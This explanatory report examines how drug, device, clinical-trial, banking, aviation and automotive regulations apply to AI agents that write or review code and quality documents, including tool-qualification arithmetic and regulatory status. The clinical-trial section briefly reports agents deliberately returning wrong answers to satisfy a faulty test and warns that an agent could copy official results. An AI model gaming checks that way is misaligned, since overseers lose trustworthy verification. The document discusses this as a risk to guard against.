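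FDA's public letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) concerns a company that told inspectors it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the standing instructions for making each product. FDA objected that nobody had properly reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance, but it didn't object to the use of AI itself. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting the procedures and specifications that affect a drug. The regulation is decades old and doesn't mention AI, but it applies whoever wrote the documents.

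The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. According to FDA's letter to the owner, the company said it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent "never told you it was required". Purolea had assumed that nothing was missing because the agent hadn't mentioned it, and developers could make the same mistake when a code review reports no problems. Someone checking the AI's documents for mistakes might not have noticed the omission unless they already knew that the law required process validation.

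Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, FDA requires an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear the agent's output. A second AI agent might well have noticed the missing process validation, but its approval would not have met this requirement.

The trade publication Quality Digest argues that everything in the letter about AI resulted from more ordinary failures. Inspectors did find insects and filth in the factory, and the company hadn't tested its finished products for harmful microbes. Skipping process validation would also have been a violation if a human consultant had forgotten to mention the requirement. But FDA treated the failure to review the AI's documents as a violation in itself.

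The letter's implications for software are less clear. A warning letter gives FDA's view of one company's violations and creates no new rule. The condition for restarting covers any AI output used to meet the manufacturing rules, so one could reasonably infer that a person must also clear AI-written code for a production line. However, FDA's examples were procedures and specifications, not code.

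### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug factories

European regulators have gone further by drafting guidance specifically on AI in drug manufacturing. The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, would become part of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, consulted on it with the European Commission from July to October 2025.

The guidance isn't final. EMA (2026), the EU's medicines agency, reported in February that the draft had received about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027 as the publication date. The annex was still a draft on 4 November, when the consultant Sachin Bhandari wrote about it in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* for Pharmaceutical Online.

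The draft covers trained models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input. Large language models and other generative AI "should not be used in critical GMP applications". For less critical work, the draft permits them but makes qualified people responsible for ensuring the outputs are suitable.

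The draft contains nothing about AI that writes or reviews software, so how this would apply to generated code is open to interpretation. A language model may give different answers to the same question, but a program it writes can be predictable. One could therefore argue that only the finished program matters, and that the existing rules for computerised systems cover it. One could also argue that a model which approves the code for a critical system is itself in critical use.

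Its clauses on human review are more relevant to code. If a model only informs a person's decision, the manufacturer may test the model less thoroughly. In exchange, the manufacturer must describe the person's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output.

The draft does not require a person in every decision, either. It allows a suitable model to replace an existing process if the model performs at least as well, so the manufacturer has to know how well the existing process performs. If human inspectors find 92% of cracked vials, a model that finds 90% would fail this test even if it were much faster. A manufacturer that had never measured its inspectors couldn't apply the test. Few software teams have measured how many defects their human reviewers find, so most couldn't apply the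 same test to code review.

PIC/S also calls for independent evidence. The people who develop a model should never have had access to the data used to test it, and a process expert must approve the acceptance criteria before testing starts. Published benchmarks for review agents often lack this independence, since a model may have been trained on popular open-source projects.

The ban on language models may not last. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, and the agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to find out what safeguards would make that acceptable. The agency asked experts what human oversight is still necessary when automatic safeguards are in place, and what evidence would show that those safeguards work. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of safeguards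 and oversight would be enough.

### Software that helps make medical devices

Medical device manufacturers must validate the software they use in their factories and quality systems for its intended use. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) recommends ways to do that, but the guidance is not binding. It came out on 3 February and replaced a version from the previous September.

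The FDA guidance mainly recommends that manufacturers match the effort they put into checking software to the risk it poses. A manufacturer identifies what the software is for, considers how a failure could affect the safety or quality of the device, and chooses its checks accordingly. FDA names AI tools among those the approach can cover. It also lets manufacturers use validation work by a software's developer or supplier, so a vendor's test results for a review agent could form part of the evidence.

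The guidance covers the programs that run the production line, and FDA also counts development tools that test or monitor those programs as software that supports production. A review agent seems to belong in this category. If it does, the manufacturer would have to validate the agent as well as the code it reviews.

Suppose a maker of infusion pumps has a program that records whether each pump passed its final test, and a review agent checks changes to that program. If engineers also test every change, a defect that the agent misses still has to get past them. If the agent is the sole approver, a missed defect could lead the program to record faulty pumps as sound. The agent is the same in both cases, but the second use would call for much stronger evidence. (The code inside the pump itself is outside this guidance. FDA covers the validation of device software separately.)

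### Two programmers and one clinical trial

Clinical trials already use independent checking that an AI could plausibly take part in. The company running a trial, called the sponsor, collects measurements from patients, and programmers write code that turns these measurements into the tables regulators use to judge a drug. A mistake in that code could make the drug look better or safer than it is.

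In independent double programming, two people write the same analysis separately:

1. A statistician writes an analysis plan and a detailed specification for each result.
2. The production programmer writes the program that creates the official result.
3. A second programmer, using the same specification and data but not the first programmer's code, writes another program for the same result.
4. A comparison tool lists every value on which the two results differ.
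5. The programmers find the cause of each difference, correct the program or the specification, and repeat the comparison until the results match.

Suppose the specification defines a patient's starting blood pressure as the last reading before the first dose. One patient has a reading of 142 at 9:00, takes the first dose at 10:00, and has a reading of 138 at noon. Twelve weeks later the reading is 130. The production programmer looks only at dates, takes 138 as the starting value, and calculates a fall of 8. The second programmer also looks at the times, starts from 142, and calculates a fall of 12. Comparing the two results makes the error easy to find.

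If the specification had said "the last reading on the first day", both programmers would have started from 138 and reported a fall of 8. Their results would have matched, even though the drug may already have been working by noon. Double programming is therefore a poor way to catch a mistake in the shared specification, although it is good at catching one programmer's slip.

Regulators generally don't insist on this method. The main international guideline on running clinical trials, E6(R3), comes from ICH, a body through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards. Under the guideline, the sponsor should ensure "appropriate and documented quality control of statistical programming and data analysis". That passage doesn't specify a method or whether a person has to do the checking. The guideline also requires analyses to be traceable, according to *International Council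 for Harmonization updates Good Clinical Practice guideline*, an article on the trade site SelectScience.

PHUSE, an association of people who work with clinical trial data, looked at guidelines from ICH and from regulators in the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, and found that most set out principles and leave the method to the sponsor. The exception it mentions is a guide from the British regulator, the MHRA, which suggests double programming and peer review as possible techniques. Double programming usually isn't a regulatory requirement, though staff may come to think it is if their company's own procedures make it compulsory.

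ICH tells sponsors to concentrate their quality control on the more critical data, so they can vary the amount of checking. A sponsor might use double programming for the result used to judge whether the drug works, and have a colleague read the code that produces a list of patients' ages.

### Could an AI be the second programmer?

ICH's sentence on quality control does not rule this out, but the sponsor would have to show that using an AI was appropriate and document what it did. How convincing that would be depends largely on who or what wrote the first program.

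The best arrangement is for a person to write the production program and an AI to write the second. The AI may make mistakes, but comparing the two programs' results exposes any that change the result, unless the person made the same one. The sponsor also doesn't have to rely on the AI's opinion of the person's code, because the check only compares numbers. The main drawback is the time people spend on differences caused by the AI's own errors.

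If an AI writes both programs, matching results are weaker evidence that the results are correct, because the programs' errors may be correlated. Suppose each program gets 2% of its results wrong. If the errors were independent, both programs would be wrong on 0.4 of every 1,000 results, but with a correlation of 0.3, they would both be wrong on about 6. Comparing the programs would still catch some of these errors, since two wrong results may differ. Using the same model to write both programs is especially doubtful because Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from one model tend to fail together.

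Unclear specifications are another problem. A human programmer who doesn't understand "the last reading on the first day" may ask the statistician what it means. Two AI programmers may both choose the most common interpretation and produce matching results, so nobody notices that the specification was unclear. A sponsor could reduce this risk by having each agent list its assumptions and giving the lists to the statistician, even when the results match.

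The sponsor would also have to protect the independence of the second program. A coding agent that can open the whole project may read the production code, or may find the official results and adjust its own program until it reproduces them. This is plausible because many of the agents in Vaid's experiments deliberately returned a wrong answer to satisfy a faulty test. The second agent should have no access to the production program or its output, and the comparison should run where the agent can't change it. A person should look at any differences before the agent does, because seeing the official values would give it the answers.

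A cautious sponsor could begin by adding an AI to the two human programmers on a few trials. That would show how often the AI and the second programmer each find errors that the other missed.

EMA expected a mature draft of its annex on computerised systems in clinical trials by late 2026 and planned a workshop on AI in clinical development for early 2027.

### What the Bank of Thailand requires

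Banks face a similar question when AI writes the code that decides who gets a loan. The Bank of Thailand issued a policy on 12 September 2025 that commentators on this question describe differently.

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, reads the policy as requiring human participation or oversight whenever a bank uses AI for a strategic function, such as approving loans, new accounts, deposits, withdrawals and transfers. Mondaq's legal summary, *Thailand Issues AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers*, also describes human oversight as a required part of decision-making, but adds that the amount should depend on the risk. By contrast, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) calls the policy voluntary.

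A supervisor's guidelines can be hard for a bank to ignore even when they are legally voluntary, so these descriptions may differ less than they seem to. All three concern AI that a bank uses in its operations. If a model recommends rejecting a loan, the policy bears on whether a person considers that recommendation. But if a coding agent writes a conventional program that rejects anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, no AI is involved when the program runs, even though an AI wrote the rule.

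Kang argues that the need for oversight then shifts to how the code is written. The argument makes sense, because a bank is responsible for its software whoever wrote it, and one wrong line could affect thousands of applicants. But the Bank of Thailand has not endorsed Kang's extension of the policy, and Mondaq's summary doesn't mention generated code.

### Kang's three tiers

Kang, who works at the technology company DoiT International, proposes sorting coding tasks into three tiers by risk. The tier depends on whether the code affects a strategic function, how close it is to customers, whether the bank can reverse a mistake, and how sensitive the data is. The last two columns below give the middle set of assumptions in Kang's productivity model, with speed measured against an unsupervised coding agent.

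| Tier | Example | What a person approves | Assumed share of tasks | Assumed speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the threshold for approving loans | The plan before the agent writes code, and later the release | 10% | 55% |
| 2 | Updating the transfer screen in a banking app | The release | 20% | 85% |
| 3 | Adding a field to an internal log | Nothing, unless monitoring finds a problem | 70% | 98% |

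Even in the top tier, Kang doesn't explicitly require anyone to read every line of code. The person reviews the agent's plan, can change it, and later looks at evidence such as test results and security scans before authorising the release. Approving the plan early helps because a person can catch a misunderstood requirement while fixing it takes little rework. The final check of the evidence depends on the quality of the tests behind it.

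Kang estimates that a bank using this system would keep about 91% of the speed of unsupervised agents, with a range of 84% to 97%. The 91% is the weighted average of the numbers in the table: 0.10 × 55 + 0.20 × 85 + 0.70 × 98. Nobody measured those numbers at a bank, and Kang labels the result as a model. The estimate also depends on strategic code being rare. A team that works mainly on lending might have half of its tasks in Tier 1 and a quarter in each of the other tiers. With the same assumed speeds, it would keep only 73%.

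The sorting procedure also has a flaw. It applies its rules in order and stops at the first one that fits. It sends code for a strategic function to Tier 1, then code that customers use directly to Tier 2. Later rules send a task to Tier 1 if its classification is uncertain or if strategic code directly depends on it, but the procedure never applies them to code that customers use directly.

The published procedure can lower a task's level of oversight when its risk rises, although Kang states that this can't happen and gives a short proof. For example, an internal tool that connects directly to the loan approval code goes to Tier 1 because of that connection. If the bank then opens the tool to customers, a customer rule earlier in the procedure applies first and the tool drops to Tier 2, although it has become riskier. For the same reason, an uncertain classification doesn't lead to Tier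 1 if customers use the code directly. Moving the two later checks, for connections and for uncertain classification, ahead of the customer rules would fix both problems.

A task can also move to a lower tier after at least 20 clean releases in a row, if monitoring has found no anomalies, people have rejected fewer than 5% of the changes, and the compliance staff agree. Twenty releases is a small sample, since a task that caused a problem in one release in 20 would still have a 36% chance of 20 clean ones in a row. The limit on rejections could also reward the wrong behaviour, because reviewers who approve everything will always meet it.

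Kang recognises that people may start approving changes without thinking, and suggests tracking how long they spend on each review and how often they change something. These figures could help identify a reviewer who approves large changes in ten seconds, but they are less useful for judging someone who leaves the page open for ten minutes or who changes little because the code is good.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

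Kang also links the top tier to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include most systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

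For a credit-scoring model, Article 14 covers whether a bank employee can understand and overrule a score, not who has to review the model's source code before release. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include writing or reviewing code, so a coding agent doesn't become a high-risk system just because a bank's programmers use it. If the agent helps build a high-risk system, that system's provider still has to meet the Act's other requirements, such as those on testing and quality management.

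Article 14 specifies how many people must check one kind of result, a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no comparable rule for software changes.

The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The requirements would then apply by 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and by 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. In June 2026, a data group run by EMA and national medicines agencies asked Commission staff to work out what the final text would mean for medicines.

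### Somebody to answer for the decision

The best argument for requiring a person is that someone must be able to answer for the decision. An inspector can ask a quality manager what they checked and why they were satisfied. The manager can refuse to release a product, and may lose their job for releasing a bad one. An AI agent can explain a decision, but it can't bear the consequences. Without a responsible person, a company could blame the agent, much as Purolea did. FDA already rejects a similar excuse about contractors. It told Purolea's owner that a manufacturer remains responsible for its drugs even when another company makes them.

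However, a person can be responsible for a decision without inspecting every item, as a factory manager is for millions of tablets. Similarly, a named engineer could be responsible for how a company tests, limits and monitors its review agent, while the agent approves individual changes. The European draft already accepts a similar arrangement for models that have passed thorough testing. FDA's condition for Purolea is stricter and requires a person to clear everything the agent produces, but Purolea had shown no evidence that its agent was reliable.

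A person can also approve every item and still miss a pattern of errors. In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool sorted manufacturing problems by risk. The quality team had to approve each classification, and each one looked reasonable. When the company later compared several months of results, it found that the tool had rated every problem at one site as low or medium risk, although some were serious. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it gave a low rating when words such as "sterile" were missing.

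Bhandari reports this from consulting work and doesn't name the client, so it shows only that such a failure can happen. The approvers may not have been careless, because the procedure had them review one item at a time. If one problem in ten is normally high-risk, a single "medium" rating is no cause for suspicion, but 60 ratings in a row without a "high" would happen by chance only about 2 times in 1,000.

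Afterwards, the company required a formal assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it hadn't been trained on. A team could likewise assess a review agent before letting it approve code in a new language or for a new system. It could also compare the agent's verdicts across projects every few months. If the agent hasn't flagged any changes to the payments code for several months, someone should find out why, even if a person signed off on all of them.

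## What would a review agent have to show to count as verification in aircraft and car software?

Aircraft and car makers have long used programs to check other programs, and their standards define when a project may rely on the result. A project can use almost any tool if people or other tools fully check its output. If the output isn't fully checked and lets the project skip or shorten a required check, the project must qualify the tool by documenting evidence that it does the job dependably. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety regulator, took the same position on AI in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. AI tools may need no qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Otherwise, the amount of qualification should match the risk.

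In practice, this rule is much easier to satisfy for an agent that writes code than for one that reviews it. Engineers can review and test a generated function just as they would a colleague's, so the generator needs no qualification. But when a review agent reports that a function is sound, the only full check of that report is to review the function again. That second review is then the required one, and the agent's review only supplements it.

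Having a person read the agent's comments doesn't solve this, because nobody has then checked the functions it passed.

### Software levels and independent checks

The main standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that airborne software meets the safety regulations. The FAA's guidance, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), is voluntary, but a company that uses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

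DO-178C assigns software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the project must meet and how many of those it must meet with independence.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
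| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Under DO-178C, verification is independent when someone other than the author does the checking. A tool can also provide this independence if its check is equivalent to a person's, so a project that wants an agent to do the review has to show that equivalence.

Aircraft makers have good reasons to try using review agents for verification. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes a Level A project that switched to short development cycles. The team found and fixed defects much faster but had to repeat verification work in every cycle, and Umer recommends automating more of that work.

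### One agent in four roles

Suppose an autopilot must disconnect if its two airspeed sensors differ by more than 10 knots for two seconds without a break. The programmer starts a timer when the sensors disagree but forgets to reset it when they agree again. Several brief disagreements could then add up to two seconds and disconnect the autopilot. The code would pass a test with one long disagreement and a test with one short disagreement. A reviewer who compares the code with the words "without a break" in the requirement could spot the mistake.

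If the autopilot is Level A software, DO-178C requires an independent check that the code complies with detailed requirements like this one. Whether a review agent needs qualification depends on what the project does with its verdict. DO-330, a companion standard on tools, has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5. DO-178C picks the level using three criteria, which LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, summarises:

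- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the project also uses its output to justify reducing *other* verification or development work.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the project relies on it only for the check it automates.

The next table applies these criteria to the autopilot's review agent.

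| What the agent does | Criterion | If the software is Level A | If it is Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews code that a person also reviews in full | None | No qualification | No qualification |
| Replaces the required review of code against requirements | 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Replaces that review, and its approval also justifies dropping some tests | 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Rewrites faulty code that nobody then verifies | 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-3 |

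A tool that replaces the required review needs only the lowest level of qualification, even for Level A software. Pothon (2013) gives a similar example in *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide to the tool standard. A program that checks whether code follows the project's coding standard is a criterion 3 tool, and the project gets credit only for the coding-standard objective.

Criterion 2 is stricter for Level A and B software because DO-178C uses several kinds of check as successive filters, and the project is removing an additional filter. (Pothon's guide prints "criteria 3" in this passage, but the context shows it means criterion 2.) If the agent missed the timer fault, more thorough tests might still catch it, unless the project had dropped those tests because the agent approved the code.

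Pothon also describes how a project could extend a tool's role gradually. The project first qualifies the tool at TQL-5 and records how it performs in use. If the record shows that some other verification activity never finds an error, the project can propose dropping that activity and qualifying the tool at TQL-4. This could suit a review agent, but only if the people doing the other check still look carefully. If they have started approving everything, they will also report no errors.

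### What TQL-5 requires

Qualification at TQL-5 needs no data from the tool's developer. A project could therefore, in principle, qualify a commercial language model without knowing how the company trained it. The project has to do the following:

1. Write operational requirements that state what the tool must do in this project.
2. Install the tool where engineers will use it, and show that it meets those requirements there.
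3. Confirm that the requirements are complete enough to justify the check the project wants to drop.
4. Record and archive the tool's exact configuration.
5. Analyse the tool's known problems for any that could affect its job.

According to Pothon, the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools, provided they were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced. Europe's draft rules for AI in drug factories set a similar test. A project can't apply either test if it hasn't measured how dependable its human reviewers are.

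Language models have trouble with several of these steps, starting with the operational requirements. "Find the bugs" is too vague to test. A better requirement would be to report every sequence of inputs for which a function behaves differently from its detailed requirement. Engineers could test that on examples, but it covers so many kinds of faults that success on some is weak evidence of success on others. A coding-standard checker is easier to test because it applies a fixed list of rules, and engineers can write tests for each one.

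The tool also has to behave predictably. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same code can get different reviews. Even with the randomness switched off, a hosted model's output may vary because the way its servers group requests changes over time. DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, let projects qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Charrier (2026) argues in *AI-Based Tooling*, a presentation from the software company Wind River, that probabilistic results still don't fit a qualification process built on predictability.

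Version changes are another problem. A project can reuse an earlier qualification without further work only if the tool's version, operational requirements and environment are unchanged. If only the environment changes, for example because engineers get new workstations, the users can assess the effect themselves. If the tool changes, somebody has to work out which parts of the verification to repeat. Engineers can trace what each edit to a conventional tool affects, but retraining can alter every number inside a language model, so there is no obvious subset of tests to repeat. The agent's instructions and the program that runs it can also affect its verdicts, so somebody has to decide which tests to repeat when those change too.

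The hardest step may be analyzing known problems. A conventional tool usually comes with a list of bugs, and the project can avoid the situations that trigger them. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model. When a review agent overlooks a defect, it approves the code without crashing or displaying an error message.

TQL-4 would be harder still, because it requires a description of everything the tool can do and details of its architecture. If a supplier can't provide these, the project can try to produce the missing material itself or settle for TQL-5, which limits the tool to a smaller role.

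### What a frozen local model would fix

A project could run a model on its own computers and never update it. This would solve the version problem, since engineers could archive the model with its instructions and the surrounding program. The reviews would also be repeatable if the project turned off random sampling and kept the hardware, software and grouping of requests the same.

But a reviewer with repeatable results can still be unreliable. A frozen model might consistently find the timer fault when the variable is called "timer" and miss it when the variable is called "t2". Freezing the model also doesn't clarify its operational requirements or reveal its unknown failure modes.

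Freezing the model also means giving up improvements. A project that had frozen the best model of February 2026 would have missed the rise in CRBugBench detection rates from 48% to 72% by July, and aircraft programmes can last for decades.

### When AI also writes the code

DO-330's supporting material discusses projects that use a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one, as a qualified review agent would when checking an unqualified generator's code. According to Pothon, the project has to prevent a single error from affecting both tools. It can do this by using tools from separate teams, with separate development processes or different technical approaches. It also has to consider any components the tools share.

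Models from two companies would come from separate teams, but they may have learned from much of the same public code and work in broadly similar ways. Kim and colleagues found that models often give the same wrong answer, which suggests that using models from different companies is not enough separation. DO-330 calls for stronger separation when the objective requires independence, as code review does for Level A software.

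A review agent could produce something that a conventional tool can check. If the agent writes a formal proof and a qualified proof checker accepts it, the project relies on the checker rather than the agent. The FAA recognises DO-178C's supplement on formal methods. But conventional tools don't qualify automatically either. Dantas and colleagues list compliance with safety standards among the open challenges for ESBMC, their bounded model checker.

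### Three hundred defects without a miss

DO-330 doesn't set a maximum miss rate, but suppose a regulator and an aircraft maker agree that the agent must miss fewer than 1% of defects. They want 95% confidence in the result. If an agent misses a share m of all defects, and its misses are independent, then

chance of finding all n defects in a test = (1 − m)ⁿ

With m = 1%, this chance falls below 5% at n = 299. An agent that finds 299 representative defects without a miss therefore passes the test, because an agent with a miss rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. Limiting the miss rate to 10% would require 29 defects, and limiting it to 0.1% would require 2,995.

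Even a good agent could easily fail.

| Agent's true miss rate | Chance of finding all 299 defects |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

The project could allow for chance misses by using a larger test. It would need 473 defects to accept one miss and 628 to accept two, and it would have to decide in advance how many to accept.

Current agents would do badly on this test if they performed as they do on ordinary pull requests. Grok 4.6 had the highest detection rate on SecPRBench and still missed 22% of the flaws, so it would probably miss at least one of the first five defects. But Level A code may suit an agent better, because detailed requirements specify what each function should do. The closest comparison is Farrag's experiment on short programs with written requirements, where the models missed about 1% of the buggy programs. That is near the limit, but an agent with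 that miss rate would have only a 5% chance of passing.

Finding 299 representative defects may be harder than running the test. Planted bugs may be too easy, and defects from past reviews leave out the ones that reviewers missed, which are also harder for agents to find. Defects from one programmer or module would also provide less evidence than the same number from several programmers and modules. An agent with an overall miss rate below 1% could still have a serious weakness, such as missing timing faults. To show a rate below 1% for each of ten kinds of defect, the project would need 2,990 defects, 299 of each kind.

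The test must include sound code too, since an agent that rejects every function would find all 299 defects.

A new model version may have to take the whole test again. The project can reuse the defects only if nobody has used them to train the model or adjust its instructions. It also has to count failed attempts, because if it tries 20 versions that each miss 1% of defects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck.

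### Three billion hours without a failure

A test like this measures the reviewer, but it can't show that the autopilot is safe enough to fly. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which usually means no more than about one per billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would have to run the software for about three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without a failure. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to 340 years, but if engineers changed the software to fix a fault, they might have to start again.

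Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 and concluded that testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

Review agents may not fail independently, just as separate versions of a program may not. Three agents that each miss one defect in 1,000 would together miss only one in a billion if their misses were independent. Confirming that figure by experiment would require testing them on about three billion defects. DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to software at any level. Instead, it requires several kinds of evidence about how people specified, wrote and checked the software, and a qualified review agent would supply only one of them.

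### The same agent in a car

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, assigns safety requirements a level from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D for the greatest risk. To decide whether a tool needs qualification, a project determines its tool confidence level (TCL) from two factors. Tool impact is whether the tool could introduce an error into safety-related software or fail to detect one. Tool error detection is how confident the project can be that it would prevent or catch the tool's mistakes.

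| Could the tool cause or miss a safety-related error? | Confidence in preventing or catching its mistakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1, no qualification |
| Yes | High | TCL1, no qualification |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2, qualification |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3, most demanding qualification |

Suppose the review agent checks the code for a car's brakes. If a person still reviews all the code, the project can argue that the human review and the later tests would catch what the agent misses, so the agent is at TCL1.

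If the agent replaces the human review, its TCL depends on the other checks. If a separate team tested every requirement thoroughly enough for the project to claim high confidence in catching the agent's mistakes, the agent would stay at TCL1 even though nobody repeats its review. High confidence would be hard to defend, though, because projects review code partly to find faults that tests miss, like the one in the autopilot's timer. Medium confidence seems more realistic. If the same model also wrote the tests, TCL3 would be the safer choice.

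ISO 26262 therefore gives more weight to later checks than DO-178C does, but DO-330's supporting material also discusses lowering a tool's qualification level when other activities would probably catch the same errors. Pothon stresses that a project has to work this out closely with the certification authority. A low tool confidence level doesn't by itself let a car maker drop human review. ISO 26262 separately recommends methods for checking code, including inspection, and the project would have to justify using an agent instead.

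For a TCL3 tool on ASIL D software, ISO 26262 most strongly recommends either validating the tool or using one developed under a safety standard. General-purpose language models weren't developed that way, so validation is the realistic option, and it again raises the problem of finding enough representative defects. The standard also accepts evidence from past use, which it recommends more strongly at lower safety levels, but that evidence applies only to the version of the tool that produced it.

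*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) argues that language models are unacceptable on their own as a source of certification evidence for car safety because they tend to invent things. It proposes tying the model to a database that links each requirement to its implementation, its verification and the relevant clause of ISO 26262. The proposal concerns safety documents more than code review, but a similar database could help a review agent find the requirement each function is meant to satisfy.

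### AI in the vehicle and AI in the workshop

Much of the recent rule-making on AI covers models that operate inside a vehicle, not agents that review code. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air-traffic systems. The draft covers only models that stop learning before use, and only up to Level C. It could apply to a camera system that recognises a runway, but not to an agent that reviews the camera's conventional code. Its publication date has slipped from June to the end of 2026.

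Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* describes EASA's planned project on trustworthy AI tools as separate from its rule-making on AI trustworthiness. EASA's September discussion paper gives the clearest statement of its approach to tools, but it is not binding.

International standards bodies are closer to detailed guidance. A technical report from ISO/IEC (2024) covers the use of AI to design and develop safety-related functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft series that follows it, ISO/IEC TS 22440, explicitly includes using AI to verify those functions. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix could give projects a more specific test than the current standards do. The series was still unfinished in the spring,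 when the comment period on its third part closed.

The FAA has provided less detail on tools. Its AI roadmap (FAA) recommends treating AI as a tool, not a human, and assigning responsibility clearly. Unmanned Airspace reported that the agency planned a policy statement for late 2024 asking applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in preparing documents. According to *BWB and AI* (2026), a mid-2026 post on the consultancy JDA Solutions' blog, the FAA still had no rule or advisory circular for aircraft designed with AI, and such designs would have to meet the existing safety requirements.

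The FAA has also barred its own employees and contractors from citing generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). The interim policy, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), took effect in March 2025 and had a cancellation date one year later. It didn't apply to aircraft makers, so it didn't prohibit them from using a review agent.

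None of these documents reports that a project has qualified a language model for aircraft or car software, or that a regulator has accepted one in place of a required review. This may still have happened privately, because projects qualify tools for their own systems and don't have to publish the results.

Charrier advises keeping a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes, but still sees value in using AI to write missing requirements for existing code and to generate tests from plain-language descriptions. Engineers can check the requirements and tests before relying on them, so neither use depends on trusting an AI's report that it found nothing wrong.
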